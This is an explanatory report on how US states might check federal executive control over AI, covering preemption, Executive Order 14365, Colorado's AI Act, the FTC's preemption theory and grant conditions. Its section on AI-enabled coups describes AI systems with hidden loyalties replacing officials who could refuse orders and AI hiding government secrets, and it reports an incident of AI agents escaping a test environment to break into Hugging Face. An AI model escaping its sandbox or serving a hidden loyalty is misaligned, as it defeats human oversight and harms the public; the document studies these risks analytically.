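# State governments as a counterweight to federal executive power over AI

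## What powers do states hold, and what would presidential control over AI mean?

The United States Constitution divides governing power between a national government and fifty states that hold authority of their own, an arrangement called federalism. Each state has its own constitution, legislature, courts, police and governor, and none of these answers to the president. The federal executive consists of the president and the departments, agencies and armed forces that answer to the president. In 2025 and 2026, the federal and state governments fought repeatedly over who may write rules for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and over the use of AI in policing and surveillance. Those disputes raise the larger question of whether the states could constrain a president who sought control over AI itself. The answer depends partly on the law and partly on whose help the president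 would need.

### Federal powers and state powers

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, known as enumerated powers. Congress may, for example, tax and spend, regulate commerce among the states, and raise armies. A state legislature needs no such grant and may pass any law for the health, safety and welfare of its people unless the federal or state constitution forbids it. Lawyers call this general authority the police power, and it covers matters such as building codes as well as policing. The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791 as part of the Bill of Rights, confirms that powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states remain with the states or the people.

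On paper that leaves the states with most government powers, but in practice the enumerated powers have grown very large. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, reasoning that many such farmers together affect the national market. Training an AI model and selling access to it across the country falls much more clearly within Congress's power. Few lawyers doubt that Congress could regulate AI developers and override most state laws about them.

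The Tenth Amendment protects states more against federal orders than against federal laws that displace their own. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court has drawn from the amendment, the federal government may not order states to enact or administer a federal programme. For example, Congress can displace California's rules for AI developers, but it cannot require California's police to enforce the federal rules.

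### Preemption and the limits of an executive order

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Preemption is the displacement of a state law by a federal statute or a regulation made under one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two kinds, one of which is express preemption, where the text of the federal law states that it displaces state law. For example, in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The wording of such a bill determines which state laws it displaces. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the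 target as laws on AI development, which is narrower than every law that touches AI.

In implied preemption, the statute doesn't expressly override state law, so judges must infer preemption from what Congress did. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so completely, or the federal interest so dominates it, that no room remains for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry immigration papers because Congress had occupied the field of registering foreign nationals. Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws. Obstacle preemption is looser. According to a short guide from Duke University (2022), a state law may be preempted even if a company can comply with both laws, because compliance would undermine the federal goal. The result therefore depends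 a lot on how a judge interprets that goal. Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which preserves certain kinds of state law, but its effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. An executive order, which is a president's written instruction to the federal executive, is weaker and cannot by itself repeal a state law. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties but does not mention presidential orders. In the classic example of the limits on such orders, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary in 1952 to seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power.

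A president can still use an executive order to direct federal agencies against a state, as President Trump did in December 2025 when Executive Order 14365 set them to contest state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has fought every federal preemption move since then, and its position is the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC has the stronger argument about presidents acting alone, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency can displace state law when a statute authorizes it to.

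State AI laws therefore have a good deal of legal protection against a president acting alone, but little against a president and Congress acting together.

### Governors and attorneys general

A state resists the federal government mainly through two officers, one of whom is the governor. The governor signs or vetoes bills, directs state agencies and the state police, and can declare an emergency. The governor also commands the state's National Guard, a part-time military force, unless the president federalizes it (places it under federal command).

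A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer, who enforces its laws and sues on its behalf. Attorneys general use consumer protection statutes to investigate companies, including AI developers, and they also sue the federal executive. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so a governor who wants to avoid conflict with the White House often cannot stop those lawsuits. Attorneys general also pool their work, and their national association, NAAG, publishes a manual, *The Law of Preemption* (2020), with chapters on arguments that state lawyers can raise against preemption and on preemption by federal agencies.

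Neither officer can give orders to federal employees. Intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly, or from discriminating against it or those it deals with. States mostly influence the federal executive indirectly, through companies, land, data, courts and their own staff.

### Four routes to control

A president could gain control over AI by removing rival regulators. If state AI laws fell and Congress didn't replace them, the federal executive would decide what rules, if any, applied to AI. The straightforward way to remove state laws is to persuade Congress to preempt them, or override them by federal statute, while suing the states is slower. A president might also use spending conditions, which are requirements a state must meet to receive federal money.

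Directing or taking over the AI companies would go further. A president can influence them through government contracts and voluntary pledges, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, or use legal powers to compel them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, imagines a foreign power using AI to attack the electricity grid. Within hours, the president invokes emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The crisis passes in two days, but the surveillance and compliance systems stay in place. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies already in force and notes that courts usually defer to presidents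 who invoke one.

A president might also care more about using AI for federal surveillance and enforcement than about who owns it. American law has always rested on the assumption that officials will overlook most violations because they lack the staff to pursue them. To show what happens when AI removes that limit, Rozenshtein gives the example of a single system at the Department of Homeland Security that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action for each. Congress set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would be harsher than legislators intended. Rozenshtein also describes the same tools being used within the government. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Trump set up in 2025, used a Meta language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their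 jobs. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every government memo for loyalty to the president's wishes.

Armed force backs the other powers. A president commands the regular military, armed federal agents and, once federalized, the National Guard. Troops cannot write AI policy, but they can hold a building or protect federal agents whom a city wants gone.

| Route to control | State powers that might hinder it |
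|---|---|
| Remove rival regulators | Passing AI laws; suing over preemption and spending conditions |
| Direct or take over AI companies | Company law and AI safety laws; control over land, electricity and water for data centres |
| Use AI in surveillance and enforcement | Withholding state officers and state data; suing or prosecuting federal officers; regulating contractors |
| Back these with armed force | The governor's command of the Guard; lawsuits over deployments; state criminal law |

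A president could have legitimate reasons for most steps along these routes. A president may want one national rule for AI because fifty different state rules are burdensome, and voters may have elected that president to enforce immigration law more strictly. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, grant that an executive with more AI is not inherently a problem and might serve the public better than the present bureaucracy, but they worry about what happens to the old restraints on executive power.

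### When a leader no longer needs people

The most detailed version of that worry is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper starts from the old observation that nobody seizes a country alone. Soldiers have to march, police have to make arrests and clerks have to process the paperwork, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In South Korea in December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers voted martial law down within hours, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them from the chamber.

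Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI would weaken this restraint. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader alone, and would then not need to win over supporters. Someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and gain an advantage in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that no opponent could match. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an "executive coup" by a sitting head of state. The executive coup matters most for the states because its leader already holds office and can present each step as ordinary government.

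O'Keefe and his co-authors explain why human officials refuse orders. The law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who went along, and officials have consciences and political views of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone designs it to, and they expect it to obey the president by default.

States resist through the same kind of refusal. When a sheriff will not hold prisoners for immigration agents, the agents must find the labour elsewhere. If AI supplies that labour, the refusal hinders them less. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, in which 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000. A federal agency that achieved even a tenth of that gain in choosing targets and preparing cases would need much less help from states. States can also withhold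 data, such as driving-licence photographs, but federal agents can buy some of what they need. By Rozenshtein's figures, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, holds more than 60 billion images.

AI cannot yet replace people in all enforcement work, though. Maven can analyse video, but arrests and patrols still require people for now. A data centre also needs land and a grid connection, no matter how reliably its software follows orders, so state powers over physical things should hold up better than the power to refuse to help the federal government.

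Some critics doubt that AI could enable a seizure of power. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, likens forecasts that advanced AI could overthrow the US government to apocalyptic prophecy. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out more specific objections. AI may hit a low ceiling in skills that matter for seizing power, such as persuasion. Existing institutions may respond in time, since almost everyone stands to lose, including most people who already hold power. Would-be autocrats may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. A commenter on the coups paper on the forum LessWrong argued that a leader who relied on AI anyway would have few humans left to keep it in check, and might hand power to it by accident.

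Recent events have weakened the objection about ceilings most, at least for hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), argues that such a model reduces the number of people a plotter needs for targeted disruption. But governing a country takes much more than disrupting an opponent. The federal executive has also been slow to change. Its inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That count measures how widely agencies have adopted AI, not how much authority they have given it. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues judged that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch.

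These replies weaken the argument, but it still gives states reason to worry. A president does not have to replace every soldier and clerk, because each task that AI takes over removes some people whose refusal might have mattered. Congress could influence how fast that happens by requiring AI systems in government to follow the law and comply with court orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues list ways to study how to do this.

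### Blocking, delaying and exposing

A check blocks an action if the action cannot go ahead while the check is in force. A final court judgment against a troop deployment blocks it, provided the federal executive obeys. A check delays an action if it only makes the president take longer or spend more money to carry it out. A check exposes an action if it brings the facts to people who can respond, such as judges, legislators, reporters and voters. One lawsuit can do all three at different stages. For example, the state's lawyers might obtain internal documents, a judge might pause the policy while the case runs, and a final ruling might end it.

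Delaying a federal action in court helps only if others use the time, for instance through an election or action by Congress. A court also cannot pause an action that is over before a judge hears of it. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects an intrusion at 3:47 in the morning and cripples foreign networks within three minutes, before any officer knows of it. Lawyers would have more time to challenge a takeover of an AI company, since contracts, staff and buildings do not change hands in minutes.

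AI could also reduce leaks from inside the government. Americans learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people in the government talked, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that officials will build AI systems to keep secrets. They add that an AI system acting online may leave no sign that it belongs to the federal government, in which case a state attorney general who found a victim would be unable to identify a defendant. If leaks stop, the information that states can compel through disclosure laws for AI companies and demands for documents in court becomes more valuable. But exposure alone does not stop misconduct, because a president whose party controls Congress and whose voters approve can continue openly.

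## Can a president override state AI laws without Congress?

Executive Order 14365 is the most extensive attempt a president has made to block state AI laws without a new statute. President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block them itself. He acknowledges in the opening section of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a single national standard. Until one exists, he wants federal officials to restrain the most burdensome state laws.

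The order cancels no state law. Each working section gives a federal official a task, and most of those officials have been slow.

| Section | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| 4 | Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list by 22 June |
| 5 | Commerce to tie broadband money to state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Overdue on 24 April |
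| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when consumer law preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft on 1 July |
| 8 | White House advisers to recommend a preemption law | No date | Released on 20 March |

### What became of the order

The attorney general could already sue states without an executive order. Federal lawyers sued Arizona over its immigration law in 2010, which led to the Supreme Court's *Arizona* ruling on field preemption. The task force adds a group of lawyers who work only on challenging state AI laws. Trump suggested they argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reads the order as also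 allowing any other argument the Justice Department can devise.

Eleven months after its creation, the task force appears not to have sued California, New York or Illinois. Those states are the obvious targets if the aim is to free the leading AI companies from state rules, because all three have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

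The Commerce Department almost certainly did not publish its list of state AI laws on 11 March 2026, although AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) gives that date and names laws on the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) counted the list among the overdue items on 24 April, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported on 22 June that Commerce had yet to publish it. The wiki also dates the FTC's statement to 11 March, almost four months before the FTC released a draft. No official list has surfaced since June. Commerce issued new guidance on its broadband programme in September, but the account in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) concerned unserved homes, not AI laws.

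Even a finished list would not repeal any state laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's guide, explains that state laws stay enforceable until a court acts. The list would single out laws for lawsuits and loss of funding, and it would trigger a deadline for the FCC, which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting.

An agency that lacks authority over a subject will struggle to override state laws on it, and Congress has never clearly given the FCC authority over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not issue a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to regulate the same broadband service.

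The order's exceptions apply only to its request for legislation. Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The task force can still sue over a child safety law, although news coverage often presents the exceptions as limits on the whole order.

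Some of the administration's pressure has needed no legal authority. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. A state attorney general has nothing to challenge in court when an official phones a friendly legislator.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law Trump named in the order. It covered AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Developers and the businesses deploying these systems had to make disclosures and guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The term included disparate impact, which occurs when a system leaves one group worse off even though nobody intended it. For example, a hiring model that marks down applicants for gaps in employment might reject more women than men. Trump claimed the Act might force AI models to produce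 false results to even out such differences.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the Act in federal court in *xAI v. Weiser*, named after Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was seeking to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado held off enforcing the Act, which had not yet taken effect, and on 14 May, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional claims, the state enacted a narrower replacement.

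The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying people the equal protection of the laws, rather than on either of the arguments Trump had suggested. Its lawyers objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex, which may be hard to do without taking race and sex into account. They also objected that the Act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

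The objection to the exemption is easier to defend. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and a judge might well have doubted a law that treated some racial preferences more leniently than others. But a judge could have removed the exemption and left the rest of the Act in force. The objection to disparate impact would affect many laws outside Colorado. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it in housing cases in 2015. If a government violates equal protection whenever it tells companies to avoid unintended disparities, those federal rules may be unconstitutional too.

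Colorado replaced its 2024 Act 20 days after the Justice Department stepped in, which suggests that federal pressure achieved what the law had not. But the state was already backing away from the Act. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, months before Trump's order, they postponed its start from February to June 2026. With the new start date approaching and the legislative session closing in mid-May, they would have had to decide what to do about the Act that spring even without a lawsuit.

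Colorado was not unusual. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reported for the Associated Press that governors elsewhere had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they thought too hard on the industry. The lawsuit most likely strengthened the Coloradans who already wanted a narrower law and made delay look riskier. The revised law didn't satisfy the administration, since in July the FTC made it the main example of a suspect statute.

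Still, a president can gain from a case that never reaches judgment. In this one, the Justice Department avoided a ruling against its theory, so it can use the theory again, and legislators in other states saw what defending a contested law might cost them.

There is some evidence that states have responded to federal pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by the middle of the year and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting, without dramatically reducing the number of laws. That's hard to establish, because nobody knows how many states would have acted without the pressure. The kinds of laws states pass have changed more visibly. Levy describes a shift from general liability for biased systems to targeted laws on chatbots that talk to children, AI in the workplace,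 and AI-caused catastrophes. In December, Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, an announcement from a technology trade association, still described state regulation as expanding, with bipartisan interest.

### Interstate commerce and free speech

The order's constitutional arguments appeal to a president acting alone because a court can strike down a state AI law that violates the Constitution even if Congress hasn't passed anything.

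One legal argument against state AI laws rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. Judges have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law on the matter. Trump wrote in his executive order that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The claim has some merit, because a developer in Texas that wants Californian customers may have to change how it trains a model that people use everywhere.

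The Supreme Court heard much the same complaint from farmers in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs confined in small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the burden fell on farms that California has no power to govern. The producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere. The Court treated discrimination against outsiders as the central concern, and California's rule applied equally to Californian farmers.

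State AI laws generally pass the same test because they apply to in-state and out-of-state developers alike. California's rules fall heavily on Californian companies.

A challenger has one remaining argument, because most of the justices in *Ross* were willing to keep an older test that lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. An AI developer could argue that it cannot train a separate model for every state. That would be a good argument against a law that dictates how to train a model, but a weak one against a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident, because the developer can write one document without changing the model. A start-up facing several slightly different reporting duties has a better claim of hardship than a company with billions in revenue, but the frontier laws mostly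 target large companies.

The First Amendment poses a greater danger to the states. It limits laws that compel speech as well as those that restrict it, and Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate it by compelling disclosures. By the end of that month, xAI had sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

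That was an early ruling in one court, and disclosure laws sometimes fail. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the state was making companies give opinions on contested subjects. A duty to report a security breach requires companies to state facts, and courts usually allow states to demand facts about a product. State legislators would be wise to keep their AI laws close to that kind of duty.

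State laws about what a model may produce are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, argues that many AI outputs may count as expressive speech with the highest constitutional protection. It says the same limits would apply to a federal statute on AI outputs, and to an agency that tried to judge whether a chatbot's answers are true. First Amendment precedents that protect developers from state laws would therefore also restrict a president who wants control over AI.

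### The FTC's theory of preemption

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, it responded to Trump's order by releasing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which was still a proposal at the end of August. The commission voted 2–0 to publish it. Trump had removed both Democratic members the year before.

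Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the FTC's reasoning. The FTC reasons that AI companies have explicitly or implicitly led customers to believe that their systems are designed to produce the result the user wants, and that customers reasonably rely on this. A company therefore deceives them if it secretly trains its model for some other goal, such as correcting for historical injustice in answers to factual questions. In the FTC's view, state law does not excuse this deception, and federal law prevails over a state law that pushes a company into it. The FTC's announcement (2026) described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

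The conclusion is true if a state requires a company to deceive people, but such a state is hard to find. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that even Colorado's original Act did not expressly require ideological bias. A company that adjusts its hiring model to comply with a discrimination law can tell its customers that it has done so. Under the FTC's own theory, a sufficiently prominent disclosure cures the deception, so a company that makes one can obey both Colorado and the FTC, and impossibility preemption does not apply. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is critical of state AI regulation, knew of no state law that made it impossible to comply with both state and federal requirements.

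Obstacle preemption gives the FTC more room to argue. Arnold & Porter suggest the agency could say that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is a respectable argument, but a court that accepted it would be striking down a state law because some companies might respond to it dishonestly. The FTC would also have to explain why states have run their own consumer protection laws, many of them modelled on Section 5, alongside it for decades. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that wrote to the FTC before the draft appeared, noted that Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law.

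Some critics also dispute the premise about what customers expect. The International Center for Law & Economics collected warnings that AI companies already give, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy will never reach 100 percent. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues argued that no model is neutral, since developers choose the training data and adjust the model's behaviour, for instance to stop it from helping people build weapons. Such refusals are not usually considered a suppression of accuracy.

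Their main legal objection was that the FTC has no power to declare a state law preempted. They cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) for the rule that an agency needs authority from Congress to preempt. In a closer case from 1990, a federal appeals court set aside an FTC rule against state restrictions on optometrists because Congress had not clearly authorised the FTC to override states acting as sovereigns. That rule was a full regulation, whereas a policy statement only announces how an agency intends to read and enforce the law, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

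If the FTC adopts the statement, a developer that Colorado sues could still cite it in its defence. A developer that complies with Colorado's law might face an FTC investigation, which is expensive even for a company that wins. Some companies might then lobby their state to drop the law, which would give the president part of what he wanted without a court ruling. I expect the statement to matter most for rules on bias and outputs. The FTC's theory hardly applies to a duty to report safety incidents, because that duty doesn't change a model's answers.

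### The case for one national standard

The administration has a stronger policy case for overriding state AI laws than legal means of doing so. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country. Ohio voters who dislike California's rules cannot vote out the lawmakers who wrote them. Both states are represented in Congress, and the framers gave it power over interstate commerce partly because the states had obstructed one another's trade.

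Complying with fifty sets of rules also costs more than complying with one, and the burden is greatest for small companies, which cannot spread the cost of a legal department over billions in sales. The number of AI-related laws rose almost 50 percent in 2025, to 145, according to a letter urging the Commerce Department to act that was published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican.

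National security adds to the case. Only the federal government has intelligence agencies and conducts foreign policy, and it may know of threats it cannot share with fifty legislatures. The Massachusetts Attorney General and colleagues themselves mentioned that federal officials had delayed the release of certain models because the models could uncover security flaws. No state is well placed to decide whether to delay a release for that reason.

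These are good reasons for a federal law, but much weaker reasons for removing state laws before one exists, as the order's litigation and agency sections attempt to do. The patchwork is also less chaotic than the number of laws suggests. California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier laws from similar parts, so a company that writes a serious safety framework for one state can reuse much of it for the others. Waiting for Congress risks leaving harmful state laws in force for years, but removing state laws first risks letting the president alone decide what the companies must do.

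### What Congress has refused and what it might pass

Congress could settle most of this with one statute, and it has had several chances. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That count exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, there was real opposition from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general had asked Congress to drop the idea.

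Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but failed in early December, and Trump signed his order days later. The sequence resembles the steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court noted that Congress had earlier considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants. The resemblance is only partial, because Truman took property while Trump's order mostly directs officials to use powers they already have. But if one of those officials lacks the power, Congress's refusal to grant it will not help the government in court.

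The White House sent Congress its recommended framework on 20 March 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the framework covers child safety, privacy, copyright, liability and the preemption of state laws, and the administration wanted it enacted by the end of the year. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. None of the preemption proposals had become law by early December.

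H.R. 9925, the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, pairs a three-year preemption with new duties for large developers. They would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could not craft or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably block state laws that make developers write safety plans but not laws on how hospitals use AI, so the bill would most affect the frontier laws that the task force has left alone.

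The ban on states crafting laws may violate the anti-commandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) to federal orders not to pass a law. Congress can achieve nearly the same result by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, and careful drafters would write the bill that way.

Much depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage, while a ceiling stops states from going further. One bill can do both. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described a draft that would preempt conflicting state laws but let states give minors stronger protection. Companies that want uniform rules get little from a floor, because California could still set stricter ones. Unless the federal rules are good, a ceiling does little for states.

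The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections makes it harder to pass a federal law that limits state AI rules without adding federal safety duties. Supporters already needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A compromise that pairs real federal safety duties with limited preemption of state laws looks more plausible than another moratorium.

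Many state officials would accept federal rules. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They were reacting to incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and for public findings after incidents, but insisted that states keep the ability to oversee the industry.

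Whether states can enforce a national AI standard matters more to the balance of power than the exact wording of its safety rules. If only federal agencies can enforce it, a president could go easy on friendly AI companies and pursue the others, and no state could step in. Congress avoided this problem in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which preempts inconsistent state laws but lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal rules.

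## Can a president use federal money to make states drop their AI laws?

The federal government provides about a third of state revenue, according to Census Bureau figures for recent years, and in Louisiana the share has been above two-fifths. More than half of this money pays for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nearly every state has to balance its budget, so a state that suddenly lost a large federal grant would have to cut services, raise taxes or spend its reserves. A president who cannot repeal a state's AI laws could therefore try to pressure the state into dropping them by withholding federal money.

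The Trump administration raised this possibility in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called for reviewing whether states' AI rules undermined the goals of related federal funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025). In December, Executive Order 14365 directed officials to apply the idea to about $21 billion left over in a federal broadband programme. That is a small part of what states receive, and a court that reached the question would probably reject the condition. But federal officials can withhold money for a long time without imposing any condition that a state could challenge.

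### Who may attach conditions to federal money

Congress's power to tax and spend lets it attach conditions to the money it offers states, and a state that dislikes the terms can decline. Congress can therefore pay states to do some things that the anti-commandeering doctrine stops it from ordering, such as repealing a state law.

A president has no such power. A federal agency can add conditions to a grant only if Congress has authorised it to. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows a president to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but only in narrow circumstances.

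Congress also faces limits when it attaches conditions to grants. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. Congress had given Pennsylvania money for disability services under a law that listed rights for disabled people. The Court ruled that the list did not oblige the state to pay for better care, because Congress had not clearly made that a condition of the money. It added that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they accept the money.

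A condition must also relate to the purpose of the programme. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Young people were driving across state lines to drink, and the justices accepted that safe travel was one of the main reasons for building highways.

Finally, the offer must leave the state a real choice. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened to take all Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, from any state that refused to expand the programme. Chief Justice Roberts called that "a gun to the head". The Court has never said where between those two figures an offer becomes coercive.

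### Immigration conditions in court

The closest test of these rules came from a dispute over immigration. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told states that they had to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement to keep receiving transport grants. Twenty states sued in Rhode Island. Judge John McConnell blocked the condition in June and ruled for the states in November, finding that Congress had given Duffy no authority to impose it.

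The Department of Homeland Security attached similar conditions to disaster grants. Judge William Smith, in the same court, struck them down in September 2025. He found them vague and mostly unrelated to the grants, and he thought states had no meaningful choice because they had already included the money in their budgets. The department then put the conditions back into its award letters, with a note that they would apply if a higher court overturned his ruling. Smith called this a "ham-handed attempt to bully the states" and ordered the department to remove them.

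The department also directly reduced counterterrorism and policing grants to several states because those states would not help with immigration enforcement. In December 2025 Judge Mary McElroy, also in Rhode Island, ruled those cuts unlawful.

The three wins in one Rhode Island courthouse are weaker evidence than they look, because the states chose to sue there and appeals go to a court on which Democratic presidents had appointed nearly all the judges. Judges elsewhere have disagreed about similar conditions. During Trump's first term, several federal appeals courts rejected immigration conditions on the main federal grant for local policing, but the appeals court in New York upheld them in 2020. It read the grant statute as letting the attorney general set such terms. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, because the Biden administration dropped the conditions.

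Whether a president can use a grant to influence state AI laws therefore depends heavily on the wording of the grant statute, and the broadband statute is poorly suited to that purpose.

### The broadband money and state AI laws

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021, with $42.45 billion to connect homes and businesses that lack fast internet. A formula sets each state's share. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, approves each state's plan for spending it.

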